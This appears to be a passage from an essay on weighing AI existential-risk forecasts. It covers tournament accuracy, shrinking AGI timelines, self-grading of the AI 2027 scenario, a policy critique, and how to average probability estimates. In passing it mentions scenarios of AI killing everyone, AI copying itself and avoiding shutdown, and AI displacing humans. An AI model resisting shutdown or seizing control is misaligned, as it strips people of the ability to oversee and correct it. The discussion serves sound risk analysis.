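By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

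| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The odds formula gives some idea of how strongly these results favour the experts. On the Olympiad, the experts gave the actual outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so the result favours the experts by a factor of 3.7. The factors for the other three results are about 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2, and multiplying all four gives about 65. If the results were independent, a hearer who had trusted both groups equally would be almost certain that the experts understood AI progress better. But they are hardly independent, since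 whatever made language models improve faster than expected on one test did the same on the others. If she treats them as a single surprise, the factor is nearer 2.5, and she should be about 72% confident in the experts.

On climate technology, however, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts had expected faster change, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. The two fields had different experts, but a hearer might suspect that specialists tend to be hopeful about how fast their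 subject is moving, and that this happened to be roughly right for AI.

Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. It also found that the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so combining opinions helped more than choosing between the two groups would have.

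The most important result for AI risk is that individual participants' accuracy about the near future had almost no correlation with their estimates of various dangers by 2100. The institute found this by sorting participants into four bands by accuracy on the 38 questions and comparing the bands' estimates.

Accuracy and judgement about extinction may still be related. If most participants are about equally good, a test of 38 questions will rank them partly by luck, which could easily hide a real connection. But the largest record anyone has gives a hearer no evidence that the better forecasters agree with one side.

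### Newer records

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects repeated forecasts over three years from AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the spring 2026 round. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outdoes all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

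The superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts about AI progress in 2022, so it is striking that they now expect slightly faster progress. The members and questions are different now, so it is hard to say whether anyone changed their mind. The panel's forecasts already look slow, too. In an earlier report on the same panel, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

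Other forecasters have adjusted in the same direction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts and finds that all five have moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years. A forecaster who uses evidence well should be surprised in both directions about equally often, so a series of revisions that all go one way suggests that the earlier forecasts put AGI too late. The groups were all reacting to the same few years of progress, though, so they shared one large error rather than making five separate ones.

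Forecasters can also expect change too soon. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years and, in one of its two endings, kills everyone. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. They concluded that the developments they could measure had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed, and that most of its descriptive predictions were on pace. At 65% speed, a development predicted for two years after publication would take about three. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but the result was unflattering on the part that is easiest to check, and few people who warn about AI have published predictions detailed enough to grade.

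Together with the tournament results, this suggests that AI progress has so far been faster than the experts and superforecasters of 2022 expected, but slower than the best-known worriers of 2025 expected. It is not direct evidence of whether fast progress ends in catastrophe.

A hearer who consults these records usually depends on a summary of them, and summaries can mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded a result in *Introducing LEAP* after criticism from a reader. The question had asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios in 2030, but the report had presented the answers differently. In February 2026 the institute wrote that superforecasters expected AI systems to beat them on a forecasting test by 2028. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report "tells a very different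 story". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, which means a careful hearer would have to read the full report herself.

### Carrying a record over from benchmarks to extinction

Goldman's astronomer has a record of predicting eclipses, which the novice uses to judge his next prediction. Nobody has a similar record for human extinction, because anyone alive to check will find that every past forecast of it was false. This would be the case even if the next forecast were going to come true.

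Waiting until 2100 would not help a hearer much in deciding which forecaster to trust. If people are still here then, the expert who said 3% will have given that outcome a probability of 97%, and the sceptic who said 0.38% will have given it 99.62%. The ratio is 1.03, so a hearer who had trusted the two equally would then be 51% confident in the sceptic and 49% in the expert. The ratio would reach 20 to 1 only after about 110 comparable centuries without an extinction.

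So a hearer has to use a record on other questions, such as scores on mathematics tests, and assume that it carries over, which is sometimes reasonable. A person who is overconfident about one subject is probably overconfident about others, so Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast has some relevance. A record carries over best when the same knowledge produces both answers, as when one theory of orbits predicts many eclipses.

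The institute's study of forecasters who disagreed about AI is useful here because it shows what the disagreement is about. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people. Eleven were concerned about AI, all of them experts whom staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community had recommended. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, wrote and talked, with a median of 80 hours' work for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned. At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic at 0.10%. At the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%. (An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover.)

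Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The groups also had similar expectations about whether powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone would be hard even for a very capable AI, and that society would respond to the danger. The concerned participants thought that the arrival of a more intelligent species tends to go badly for other species, as it did for large mammals on most continents after people arrived.

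Scores on MATH or the Olympiad can be used to check forecasts of how capable AI will become, and the two groups agree about its long-run capabilities. A speaker who forecast every benchmark score correctly would have shown that he reads trends in AI well, but not that he is right about how hard AI is to control.

Participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that, for the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to cut the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. Sceptics said theoretical arguments didn't persuade them but real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like a step towards such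 a demonstration, but the study ended three years earlier, so we can't tell from it how far the attack would have moved them.

The researchers leave open whether a group that proves right about AI in 2030 deserves more trust about 2100. Much of the disagreement may be about dates. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned put it at 40%. The median concerned participant said AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Track records collected by 2030 will give little evidence about which of those dates is closer to right.

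### Whether such estimates should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, concluded in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on figures like these. They consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify a probability:

1. He can count similar cases, as an insurer does for car accidents. There are no past cases of an AI like this, and they think no other class of events is similar enough.
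2. He can derive it from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth. There is no such theory of advanced AI.
3. He can rely on his own judgement. This is what people who estimate the danger from AI in fact do, and nobody can measure how good their judgement is about rare or unprecedented events.

Narayanan and Kapoor's third point is the same difficulty about whether track records carry over. It matters for policy because officials would multiply these probabilities by enormous losses, so an error of a few percentage points could determine the decision. They think governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

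Some evidence suggests that the figures depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, although nobody had tested it, and even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an answer by a factor of a thousand.

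One reply is that officials can't avoid probabilities by not writing them down. A government that spends nothing on preventing a catastrophe is acting as though the chance were too small to matter, and it has no better track record to support that opinion. If the forecasts are unreliable, then 0.12% is unreliable too and shouldn't reassure anyone. Defenders of forecasting also point out that written estimates make it easier to see who disagrees with whom, and by how much. The tournament and the study of the 22 did this rather well, though they didn't settle the disagreements.

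Another reply is that people with very different estimates can agree about what to do. In surveys after the tournament's discussions, Hadshar and the institute's team asked both groups how they would spend an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, on reducing risks to humanity. Both gave AI the largest share. In the later study, one sceptic wrote that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same response, since both are "too damn high". Narayanan and Kapoor could welcome this, because they recommend measures that both worried and sceptical people support. The disagreement is then about expensive measures, which are worthwhile only if the risk is high enough.

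### Averaging the two groups

Suppose a hearer has to decide about an expensive measure and can find nothing in the records that favours either group of the 22. She might take the plain average of their estimates, 20% and 0.12%, which is about 10%.

But she could average them in another way. Put as odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 0.12% is about 1 to 832. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds together and taking the square root:

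√(1/4 × 1/832) ≈ 1/58

Odds of 1 to 58 are a probability of about 1.7%, a sixth of the first answer. Logarithms treat a change from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as being as large as one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, while a plain average hardly notices the first. Changing the inputs shows how the two methods behave:

| Sceptics | Concerned | Plain average | Average in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
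| 0.012% | 20% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.12% | 40% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

If the sceptics cut their estimate of the probability of catastrophe to a tenth, the plain average barely moves, but the average in log odds falls by two thirds. If the concerned group doubles its estimate, the plain average doubles, while the average in log odds rises by much less. The hearer's choice of method therefore determines which group has more influence on the answer.

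If she thinks that one group has the right probability and that each is equally likely to be the one, she should take the plain average, which is half of 20% plus half of 0.12%, or about 10%. Averaging in log odds makes more sense if she thinks both groups are wrong by some multiple, one too high and the other too low, because it puts her midway between them in multiples. The records could not confirm either assumption. Someone who prefers the plain average but ends up at 1.7% must think there is only about an 8% chance that the concerned group is right, and she would need to explain why.

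The averaging method matters less when people disagree less. For the tournament's 3% and 0.38%, a plain average gives 1.7% and an average in log odds gives 1.1%, a difference that would change few decisions.

Giving each group half the weight is also a choice. The institute picked the 22 because they disagreed, so the equal numbers on each side don't show how many informed people hold each view. If the hearer set the weights using the four AI results from the tournament, counted as one surprise, the experts' side would get 72% of the weight and the plain average would rise to about 14%. The hearer would then be assuming that the concerned group shares the tournament experts' record, and that a record of forecasting results on mathematics tests carries over to forecasting extinction.

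The two averages come from the same pair of estimates, but they can differ enough to decide a policy. The precaution that cost 1 unit and removed a fifth of the risk of losing 1,000 was worth taking at any risk above 0.5%. Both averages are above that threshold, although the sceptics' own estimate is not. If the precaution cost 10 units, it would be worth taking only at a risk above 5%, which the plain average exceeds and the average in log odds does not.
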